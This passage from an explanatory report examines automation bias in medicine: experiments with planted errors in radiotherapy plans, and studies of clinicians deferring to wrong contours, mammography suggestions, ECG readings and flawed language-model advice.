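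Their finding suggests that a physicist who reviews plans between phone calls and machine measurements will check them less well than one who has set aside an hour. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, since someone with limited time may be right to spend less of it on a program that is correct 98% of the time and more on a difficult plan that a trainee made by hand. But the physicist can't tell in advance which automated plans belong to the other 2%. A working group that compared automated radiotherapy planning with aviation listed complacency and overreliance among the main risks and recommended more research on human factors in radiotherapy (Callens, Malone and colleagues, 2024, *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*).

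### How much rarity matters

Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity most directly in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, to the normal screening work of a large hospital. They added them so gradually that the proportion of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each added case was read by only one of them. All had agreed to be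 in the study, but none reported noticing anything unusual about an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the signs were visible. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27% of healthy cases compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

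The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues plausibly argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But interruptions and time pressure could have raised the miss rate there, so some of the gap between 12% and 30% may not be due to the rarity of cancer. The researchers accept that a cleaner test is impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer.

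*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other objects. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, and this threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

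It makes sense for a reviewer to raise her threshold when errors are rare. Suppose an odd-looking edge is four times as common in wrong outlines as in right ones. If half of all outlines are wrong, one with this edge has an 80% chance of being wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is less than 8%. A reviewer who lets such outlines pass will usually be right, but she will also miss most of the real errors that look like this. Lowering her threshold would catch more of them but would also raise more of the false alarms described above.

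The laboratory figures may overstate the effect in clinics. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every decision whether they were right, which reminds them how rare the targets are. Plan reviewers seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign that some weaker results went unpublished.

If the mammography result is any guide, the rarity of errors alone would not cancel the benefit of better software. Halving the error rate leaves a clinic worse off only if the share of errors missed more than doubles. In the mammography experiment, the share of cancers missed rose two and a half times when cancer was about fifty times rarer.

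Reviewers may be much more likely to miss very rare errors. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in a game of spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were at least six times rarer, so as errors become rarer, the number missed might fall little or not at all. Particular kinds of error could easily be this rare in a clinic. If 20 of its 1,000 plans each had a different kind of error, each kind would appear in only 0.1% of plans. However, this evidence comes from a game, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see. The players were also looking for objects in pictures, whereas a physicist may be looking for a wrong number in a plan that otherwise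 seems fine.

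## Experiments with errors planted in radiotherapy plans

A clinic can't calculate its reviewers' detection rate from its own records. It can count the errors that reviewers catch and those found later, but not those that nobody notices, so it doesn't know the total number of errors.

Researchers deliberately put known mistakes, called *planted errors*, into plans. Because they know how many errors there are, they can calculate the detection rate, and they can include sound plans to measure specificity. They also don't have to wait for real errors to turn up. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, a training page from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, notes that a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem.

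### Mock charts

For *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) made six mock treatment charts containing 17 errors. They listed errors from incidents reported in their department and to SAFRON, an international reporting system, then used those with the highest scores for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, and at least six of them saw each chart.

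The physicists had 113 chances in total to find an error, and they found about 76 (67%). The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 75%, which is probably too narrow because the formula assumes the 113 results are independent, when they come from eight people looking at the same 17 errors.

Detection rates varied widely between errors. The physicists noticed 92% of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescribed one, and 85% of the time when a quality-assurance test was invalid. Their success with errors in the isocentre, the point in the patient around which the treatment machine turns, depended on where the error was. They caught it 93% of the time when it was on a digitally reconstructed radiograph (an X-ray-like picture computed from the CT scan), but only 38% of the time when someone had misplaced the isocentre in the planning system. Nobody noticed when a plan was made on the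 wrong CT scan, although the confidence interval of 0 to 39% implies only about six attempts.

A physicist can find a dose mismatch by comparing two numbers. A plan made on the wrong scan may look entirely consistent unless she checks which scan was used, because the contours fit the scan and the dose fits the contours. The American practice guideline for plan review lists that check, but listing it evidently doesn't ensure that people find the error.

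The 67% average depends on which errors the researchers planted. They would have reported about 92% if they had planted only dose mismatches, and might have reported zero if they had planted only wrong scans. They chose frequent and severe errors, which makes the average more useful to a clinic, but a clinic with a different mix of errors would get a different figure. The experiment also could not show how often physicists object to a chart without errors, because every chart had some.

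*Simulated Errors in Mock Radiotherapy Plans* (Gopan, Kalet and colleagues, 2016), an interim report on the project, gave a similar detection rate of 65% for 13 errors. When plans had failed their pre-treatment quality-assurance test, every reviewer noticed the failure, but fewer than 20% reported the error that had caused it. Noticing the failure is enough to hold the plan back, but someone still has to find the cause, and that is likely to be harder when the fault is inside software that nobody at the clinic can open.

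### Flawed plans in real meetings

Physicists reviewing a mock chart have good reason to expect mistakes, so Talcott, Lincoln and colleagues (2020), in *A Blinded, Prospective Study of Error Detection During Physician Chart Rounds*, tried to avoid this by working in a real clinic. Chart rounds are regular meetings, usually weekly, at which radiation oncologists review each other's treatment plans. The researchers made 20 plans with simulated errors and added them, unannounced, to the real ones. Reviewers at the meetings detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

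The study was meant to be secret, but more and more of the senior doctors became aware of it while it was running, according to an accompanying editorial by Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*. The detection rate was 33% in the first five weeks and 73% in the last four. Those percentages fit 3 of 9 plans and then 8 of 11, so the rise could be chance. If it isn't, the early figure better reflects how often errors are caught when nobody expects a test, and the overall rate of 55% is too high.

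Other features of the study could have lowered the rate. The researchers put most of the errors into palliative cases, where treatment aims to relieve symptoms, to avoid any risk of giving a living patient a flawed plan. Chera and colleagues point out that doctors may think such cases need less scrutiny. The meetings covered about 48 cases in an hour, or 75 seconds each. Detection was 75% in the first half hour and 25% in the last, and some people left early for other duties. Few people other than doctors attended, and junior doctors may have hesitated to contradict senior ones.

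Chera and colleagues nevertheless believe the result is typical of many, if not most, centres. They aren't neutral, since their own hospitals hold peer review before planning begins and they want accrediting bodies to require the same everywhere. But their explanation is plausible, because a group that spends 75 seconds on a plan can't examine much of it, however expert its members are.

The 55% and 67% don't show that physicists are better reviewers than oncologists. The two experiments used different errors, and a physicist reviewing a chart alone has a different task from a doctor in a crowded meeting. The studies also share an author, the physicist Eric Ford.

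### Three approval steps in an automated system

The Radiation Planning Assistant, whose prostate prototype appeared in the opening example, provides more direct evidence on automated planning, which neither experiment set out to test. Its developers designed it to help small clinic teams in low- and middle-income countries treat more patients. They tested the system's users because their risk analysis had found that the most common errors would come from users, not from the software or equipment.

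In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon and colleagues examined three points at which someone must approve information before the system uses it. They chose errors that had happened before, that would at least distort the dose, and that they could simulate. Each participant joined a video call, watched a training film, shared a screen and worked through a set of mock patients. The researchers told participants they were evaluating usability and did not mention errors.

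The table counts each planted error once for every person who had a chance to find it.

| Approval step | Reviewers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request form, original layout | 4 radiation oncology residents | Wrong lymph nodes, wrong dose | 6 of 8 |
| Request form, new layout | 5 other residents | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | Body partly cut off, wrong reference point, wrong isocentre | 13 of 15 |
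| Contours, first session | 1 physicist | Missing slices, one side of the target missing | 1 of 2 |
| Contours, after a software repair | 3 other physicists | Missing slices | 0 of 3 |

The residents, doctors training as specialists, compared each patient's prescription with the request form that tells the software what to plan. All four noticed the wrong dose, but two missed the wrong choice of lymph nodes in a patient with head and neck cancer. The developers' risk analysis had rated this the easiest of the seven hazards to detect. The residents complained that mistakes were easy to overlook because the form combined the node selections for three target volumes into one list.

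The developers redrew the form to show the left and right sides of the neck separately. Five new residents then reviewed the same ten requests and found every error, so detection rose from 75% to 100%. All five preferred the new layout. The change makes sense, but the evidence for it is only two missed errors, both among the four residents who used the old form. If the layout had made no difference, there would still have been a one-in-six chance of both misses falling in that group. Nealon and colleagues planned to collect more feedback before clinical use.

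**The CT scan.** Before approving a scan, the therapists had to answer six yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" would stop the system from using it. Four of the five therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and understood the danger, but then got distracted and approved all the scans. The paper's table counts this as one find out of three, which gives the 13 of 15, or 87%, shown above. The abstract gives 83%. If only a rejected scan counts as a find, the total falls to 12 of 15, because this therapist rejected none. This is the count that matters for patients, because the system would have planned treatment from scans the therapist knew were wrong.

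The contour review went badly, and the test itself was messy. The first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours and found one of the two errors. During that session a fault came to light in the software, which reported that nobody had edited the contours although the researchers had deleted several slices. They stopped, repaired the fault and started again with three other physicists, using only five sets of contours to save time. They also dropped the target with one side missing, because the first physicist said that judging a target's shape is the oncologist's job.

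That left one error, a cervical cancer target that was missing some slices. Anyone scrolling through the scan could see the gaps, but all three physicists missed them. According to the abstract, physicists detected none of the errors in this step, but that is true only of the restarted test.

These three physicists rated their confidence that they had done the task correctly at 4 out of 5 on average. Confidence was no better a guide to performance at the other steps. The distracted therapist gave the top score, as did one of the two residents who failed to notice the wrong lymph nodes.

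The physicists' explanations suggest that they missed errors more because of how the step was designed than because they couldn't spot them. They had to find and upload a file, match each contour's name to the system's name for it, and then look through a long PDF. Many saw this as a chore that moved the plan along. Several said that contouring wasn't part of their job and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the physician's judgment. The developers concluded that this approval should not count as a quality check and that radiation oncologists must review the contours thoroughly before final approval, but they did not test how well oncologists do that.

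### Wrong margins in finished prostate plans

In their 2026 experiment, Court and colleagues tested whether a physicist reviewing a finished plan would notice errors in the request form. They made 20 prostate plans, ten from typical patients and ten from a public collection of scans with difficult anatomy. Five of the plans contained errors. Four used a target margin of 3 mm in every direction instead of the protocol's 4 to 6 mm, and two prescribed 66 Gy to the prostate instead of 60 Gy, with one plan containing both errors.

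Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in RayStation. They had the protocol and each patient's prescription, but not the request form or the user guide. The researchers asked them to assume that a physician had already reviewed every plan, and did not mention margins or supply a checklist, since either could have revealed the experiment's purpose.

The reported results on prescriptions are slightly inconsistent. According to the abstract, the physicists detected 80% of the wrong ones. According to the text, four of the five physicists found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found those in the second ten. The paper's list of plans shows one wrong prescription in each half, which makes the total 7 of 10, or 70%. The text refers to two in the second half, which would make it 10 of 15, or 67%. Most of the physicists found the errors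 on either count, and none objected to a correct prescription.

Margins were another matter. The specificities in the paper convert to the following counts, with letters added to tell the physicists apart.

| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged as wrong | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% |
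| D and E | 0 of 4 each | None | No comment on margins in any plan |

Physicist A's detection of all four errors is weak evidence of skill, because someone who flagged 18 of the 20 plans at random would catch all four 63% of the time. That chance is 28% for B's 15 flags and 4% for C's ten, so only C's result is fairly good evidence of an ability to tell wrong margins from right ones. But even C's specificity was 63%, the same as the overcautious reviewer's in the earlier example, where about one flag in 20 pointed to a real error.

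D and E were not simply careless, since the physicists commented on contour quality, dose limits that were not met and a hip implant that the dose calculation had not allowed for. Years of experience made no visible difference to who checked the margins. Court and colleagues add that a rate of three in five is in line with a survey of what physicists said they routinely check.

### Why the margin was so hard to judge

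The wrong margins did not show up in the dose figures, which were calculated for the target as drawn. In these plans, 98% of the drawn prostate target received at least 59.0 Gy (the median across plans), above the 57 Gy goal. When the researchers redrew the target with the correct margin and measured again, the figure was 56.2 Gy, below the goal. The doses also fell below the 44.65 Gy goal for the seminal vesicles (from 46.2 to 43.6 Gy) and the lymph nodes (from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy).

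These shortfalls are modest, about 1 to 3 Gy at the edge of the target. How much they would harm a patient depends on how far his prostate moves between sessions.

To catch the error, a physicist had to judge the margin directly. Two physicists used the on-screen measuring tool, but found this difficult because a margin extends in three dimensions and some of the structures are small. For example, if a round prostate is 4 cm across and has a correct 6 mm margin, the gap between the two outlines is 6 mm on the middle slice but 10 mm on a slice 18 mm higher, where the surface curves inwards. If the margin is wrongly set to 3 mm, the gap on that higher slice is 5.6 mm, which looks almost right.

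The remaining physicist rebuilt the margin in RayStation and compared the result with the plan. This method seems more rigorous, but it is useful only if the reviewer knows how much disagreement is normal. The Radiation Planning Assistant expands its targets in Eclipse, and different programs process outlines slightly differently, so two correct expansions of the same prostate don't coincide exactly. Court and colleagues suggest that agreement to within 1 mm is a reasonable expectation. A reviewer who doesn't know that will flag the mismatch in a correct plan.

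The researchers also tried two visual aids. In the second ten plans, the name of each target ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", which nearly revealed the answer. D and E still said nothing about margins. The other three reviewers passed 11 of 24 correct margins as correct, up from 6 of 24. Court and colleagues conclude that the labels had no effect, which seems a little strong. But the rise isn't good evidence that the labels helped either, because the plans were different and the reviewers had had some practice.

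To test the other aid, the physicists reviewed the first ten plans again with an extra outline 5 mm outside the tissue to be treated. The outline did not improve specificity, perhaps partly because 5 mm matches neither of the protocol's distances for the prostate. Even a correct target would lie 1 mm inside the outline at the back and 1 mm outside it elsewhere. One physicist who had ignored margins began flagging them in this round, after the subject had come up.

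The developers are now changing the request form to make a wrong entry less likely in the first place.

### From the experiments to a working clinic

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in practice. Every mock chart contained some, as did a quarter of the prostate plans and a fifth of the original request forms. Only the chart rounds came closer to the usual rate, with roughly one plan containing a planted error for every 20 cases. If physicists respond to rarity as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, they will miss more errors in ordinary work. They may also raise fewer false alarms, so physicist A, who objected to nearly every margin, might object to fewer in a clinic where margins are almost always right.

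Suspicion of a test probably also raises detection. The rise during the chart rounds and the prostate reviewers' late change of mind are consistent with this. But a mock patient can't be harmed, so some participants may have taken less care than they would at work. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences on plan review.

The MD Anderson group that develops the automated planning system ran both experiments on it, as well as a checklist trial, *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022). Varian, which makes Eclipse, helps fund the project. The results are unflattering, so bias in the product's favour is unlikely to explain them. A greater concern is that all five prostate reviewers work at one institution and may share its habits.

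Court and colleagues argue that more testing would be unlikely to change their conclusion, because the result was negative. They are right about the main point, since two physicists who never look at margins are enough to show that a clinic can't assume its own physicists do. The numbers are much less certain. By the formula Gopan's team used, three out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 23% to 88%.

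The prostate experiment also left out the oncologist, who has to approve the request form, which shows the margin on screen as a number. The residents in the 2023 test checked doses and lymph nodes on a similar form, but none of the errors planted for them was a wrong margin.

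## Experiments in which experts are shown a wrong machine output

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch, but not whether the software's output changed their judgment. An oncologist might approve a bad outline because the program drew it convincingly, or because she would have drawn it the same way herself. The best way to tell is to have the same experts judge the same case from different starting points, such as a good output, a bad one or none. Researchers have run similar experiments with contours, medical images and written diagnostic advice, and the experts' answers usually shifted towards the mistakes.

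### Correcting a misplaced bladder target

In online adaptive radiotherapy, software reshapes the target outline from an earlier scan to fit the new scan at each session, and the doctor corrects the result while the patient waits. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the software's error those corrections remove.

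Thirteen physicians in Essen, Germany, corrected target outlines for patients with bladder cancer. Each case had two scans from a single treatment session, one taken before replanning and one after, when the bladder tended to be fuller. The earlier scan came with an approved outline. The physicians saw the scans side by side and had to adjust the outline on the later one until it covered the same anatomy.

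Three methods supplied the outlines that the physicians corrected. One bent the approved outline to follow the bladder and rectum, another also matched the brightness of the two images, and a third copied the outline across unchanged. In this crossover design, every physician worked through the same ten cases in three sessions, each time starting from a different method's outline. The order was random, and the physicians didn't know which method had produced the outline. The researchers could therefore compare each physician's results across the three methods. A careless physician would leave errors in every session, so carelessness alone couldn't make one method's corrected outlines worse than another's.

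To determine where each outline should have ended up, the researchers picked 13 small areas of the target's surface next to landmarks that keep their shape, such as the pubic bone or calcium deposits in the prostate. At each landmark, they lined up the two scans and copied that piece of the approved outline from one to the other. Another doctor's drawing would have been a poor standard because that doctor might have had the same bias. The approved outline was also a doctor's judgment, but the physicians' task was only to reproduce it.

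For each area, the researchers noted which of the two bending methods had produced the starting outline further from the correct position, then checked whether that method's outline was still further away after each physician's correction. With 13 physicians and 13 areas, that made 169 comparisons. If the starting outline had no influence, the outline that started further away would still be further away in about half of them. It was still further away in 151 (89.4%).

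Physicians' corrections left 70% of the initial error on average, so an outline that began 10 mm out of place ended about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43% of the error and the worst left essentially all of it. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less experience, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

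The physicians had noticed that something was wrong. They made the larger correction to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they stopped too soon. The Royal College of Radiologists warns about this kind of anchoring. An anchored reviewer looks at the scan, disagrees with the software and moves the line. A log of her edits would contain a substantial correction, which looks like evidence of careful review even though most of the error remains.

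A plausible explanation is that the true edge is blurred, so several positions look acceptable. A physician correcting the line would then stop at the first acceptable position, which is the outermost one when moving the line inwards and the innermost when moving it outwards. The experiment did not test this.

When the researchers merged all 13 physicians' corrected versions of each outline into a consensus, 62% of the initial error remained, which was not significantly better than the 70% for individuals. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but these physicians' remaining errors mostly pointed the same way because they had all started from the same misplaced line.

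### What the remaining error does to the dose

Guberina and colleagues then looked at the slivers of target tissue that lay outside the outline from the method that was usually worse. For each of the 13 slivers, they calculated an equivalent uniform dose, a single figure in which underdosed spots count heavily. With a 3 mm margin around the uncorrected outline, five slivers (38%) had a value below 95%. After correction using the consensus of all 13 physicians, the number was three (23%) with a 3 mm margin, two (15%) with 5 mm and one (8%) with 7 mm.

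The slivers were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and an error that changes direction from session to session would partly average out over a course of treatment. But the bladder tends to fill in the same way each time, so some errors may well repeat. The researchers conclude that the target margin should include an allowance for mistakes that reviewers leave uncorrected. This would work against one of the main attractions of adaptive radiotherapy, which is that it lets clinics use smaller margins.

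The 70% figure comes from areas where the two bending methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. Over the rest of the surface they typically differed by less than 2 mm, so most of the outline needed far less correction. The researchers had no known correct position in these areas, but they compared the two corrected versions and found that about 75% of the original gap remained. This suggests that the starting outline influenced the physicians in easier areas too.

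All the physicians worked at one hospital, and they had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, perhaps more time than they would have with a patient on the couch. The experiment had no condition in which they drew the target without a starting outline, so it shows that better software leads to better outlines after correction, but not whether the physicians would have done better without any software.

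### Agreement between oncologists is not accuracy

A smaller experiment did include drawing by hand. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to outline the prostate and nearby organs on scans from 15 patients. Two months later, they edited outlines that a commercial product, Limbus Contour, had drawn on the same scans. The oncologists did each task twice, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers told them there were 30 patients so that they wouldn't look for repeats. A panel of three specialists then agreed on an outline to serve as the standard.

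The table gives average Dice scores for the prostate, where 1 means that two outlines match perfectly.

| Comparison | Drawn by hand | Edited from the software's outline |
|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist with the consensus | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with the consensus | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The software's unedited outlines scored 0.74 against the consensus. Editing improved them, but not to the level that the oncologists had reached by hand.

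When the two oncologists drew outlines by hand, each one's outlines were closer to the consensus than to the other's, as expected if they made different mistakes around the same true edge. After they edited the software's outlines, their versions were closer to each other than to the consensus, as expected if both had kept some of the software's mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers added ten patients when they measured distance from the consensus.

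Suppose the software draws the bottom of the prostate 10 mm too high. Two oncologists each correct 30% of the error, so both place it 7 mm too high and agree. If they had drawn it by hand, one might have placed it 3 mm too high and the other 3 mm too low. They would have disagreed by 6 mm, but both would have been closer to the correct position.

A department that judges its software by how consistent its doctors become would rate the edited outlines higher. Consistency has some value, since it makes a patient's treatment depend less on which doctor is on duty. But it doesn't show that the outlines are right, and it makes peer review less useful, because a colleague who has kept the same mistake is unlikely to object to it.

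Accuracy fell only for structures that are hard to see. For the rectum, the first oncologist's score fell from 0.84 to 0.81, while the second's stayed at 0.86. For the bladder, which has a clearer edge, both oncologists scored slightly higher when they edited. Results for the thigh bones were similar with either method.

Dice scores can also miss local mistakes. The researchers measured the distance between outlines near their worst points, ignoring the most extreme 5%. By this measure, the software's prostate outlines were 9.7 mm from the consensus before editing. After the second oncologist edited them, they were 11.8 mm away, compared with 5.4 mm for the outlines he or she had drawn by hand. Some edits may therefore have made a local error worse even as the overall overlap improved.

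These results come from two oncologists and one product, so they can't establish how large the loss is elsewhere. The oncologists always drew by hand first and edited the software's outlines later, so the software's effect can't be separated from any change in their habits over those months. If the panel drew its consensus by hand, the standard may also have slightly favoured hand-drawn outlines.

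### Was the outline good enough to leave?

Arjmandi and colleagues offer another explanation for the light editing. The oncologists may have seen that an outline was slightly off and decided the difference wouldn't matter for treatment. That would be a deliberate judgment rather than a bias, and consistent with the Royal College of Radiologists' advice to edit a contour only when the change would affect the plan.

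The researchers' dose calculations don't settle the question. They first took plans built on the consensus outlines and measured how well the same beams covered the hand-drawn and edited targets. In one patient, 95% of the target received at least 70.0 Gy with the consensus outline, 62.0 Gy with the hand-drawn one and 65.1 Gy with the edited one. The edited target was better covered than the hand-drawn one, even though it matched the consensus less well, because the software had drawn the middle of the prostate too small and a smaller target is easier to cover.

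The researchers then made a new plan for each outline, and all the plans met the clinic's goals. This offers limited reassurance because they appear to have measured each plan's coverage against the same outline they used to build it. The prostate plans with wrong margins passed their coverage goals in the same way.

The researchers suggest interviewing clinicians after they edit. An oncologist who can point to the misplaced edge and explain why it is harmless has made a judgment rather than missed the error. The clinic's next step depends on the answer, because a doctor who saw the error doesn't need help finding it, although she may need better information about which errors affect the dose.

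### Wrong categories on mammograms

Image reading allows a simpler test, because the software's answer is usually a category or a mark and the researchers know from follow-up whether the patient had the disease. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

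| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion, and very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six. Experience more than doubled accuracy on these mammograms, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of them incorrectly. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right.

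These percentages probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. They come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to classify. BI-RADS ratings also involve some judgment, so a radiologist undecided between two neighbouring categories might reasonably follow the suggestion. To measure the harm properly, the researchers would need the same radiologists' ratings of those 12 mammograms without suggestions.

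Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI's marks were false, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. Anyone who looks at a marked artery can check whether the bulge is real, and an expert may know the normal variants that the software wrongly marks. But nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to false marks.

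### Cancers that the software did not mark

A false mark directs the reader to the mistake, but nothing on the screen points to a cancer the software has missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Automation bias in action*, using Lunit, a commercial product for reading mammograms. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. A camera tracked their eyes both times.

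The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They therefore found many of these cancers unaided but missed them when the software didn't mark them. Because each reader saw the same images both times, harder cases can't explain the difference.

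For healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A possible reason is that the product marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes a healthy woman in whose images six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. With AI, only two did, although the software displayed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The readers may have taken those low scores as reassurance.

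The order of the readings could also explain both changes. All the readers saw the cases without AI first, and they may have become less willing to recall women in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, whatever the software displayed. A crossover design, with half the readers starting with AI, would have guarded against this. The eye tracking is some evidence against a general shift, since Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as finding changes in visual search only when the software was wrong.

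Those changes were slight. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 eye fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, either for the healthy women with false marks, according to the conference abstract, or for the missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie. Either way, a change of a few per cent in eye movements seems too small to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer for about as long as before and dismissed it.

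The researchers want software makers to put more weight on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But extra marks make reading slower, from a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

*The message matters* summarises experiments on computer-aided detection programs that predate recent AI, where missing marks also caused harm. Correct marks reduced the number of cancers that people missed, but when the program failed to mark a cancer, people using it missed that cancer more often than people without the program.

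The overall effect depends on how often each situation arises. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. But *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found higher average accuracy with an approved product on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. A reader whose average accuracy improves with the software can still do worse on the cases it gets wrong.

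### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Electrocardiographs offered automatic readings long before hospitals had deep-learning software. The machine records the heart's electrical activity and prints the trace with a suggested diagnosis, which a clinician is supposed to confirm. The program is closed, but the clinician can read the trace.

Clinicians do not always correct a machine's wrong diagnosis, even when they have the heart trace it was based on. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heart rhythm and prevent clots.

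This evidence is closer to ordinary practice than the mammography experiments, because the treatment had real consequences. It is weaker evidence that the computer's reading caused the clinicians' errors, because the figures don't show how often the same clinicians would have diagnosed atrial fibrillation from the trace alone, and a rhythm that confuses the computer may also confuse a doctor. It does show that a reviewer can miss an error even when the evidence against it is on the same sheet of paper.

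### Flawed advice from a language model

With written advice, there may be no image or trace to check, so the reviewer has to compare the text with the patient's history and her own medical knowledge. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically important,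 and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

Physicians who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who saw some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% of the time in the flawed-advice group. These averages appear to cover all six patient cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases would be about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some did not read the advice.

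All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The course evidently did not fully protect them from wrong output. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

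The trial also had no group without AI, so its results can't separate the harm from flawed advice from the benefit of good advice. If the physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did no net harm and the good advice produced the whole gap, whereas an unaided score of 85% would mean the flawed advice produced all of it. Their unaided score would probably have been somewhere between the two.

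### Wrong information or automation?

Another objection is that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which may have nothing to do with automation. A physician may also make a worse diagnosis after reading a false statement in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague. To demonstrate automation bias, a study would have to show that people follow a machine's mistake more readily than the same mistake from another source.

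Researchers could test this by giving two groups of physicians the same wrong advice, telling one group that it came from a consultant and the other that it came from software, and giving a third group no advice. Suppose the physicians without advice scored 80%, those told it came from a consultant 68%, and those told it came from software 66%. The wrong advice would then account for 12 points of the loss, and attributing it to software rather than a consultant for only 2.

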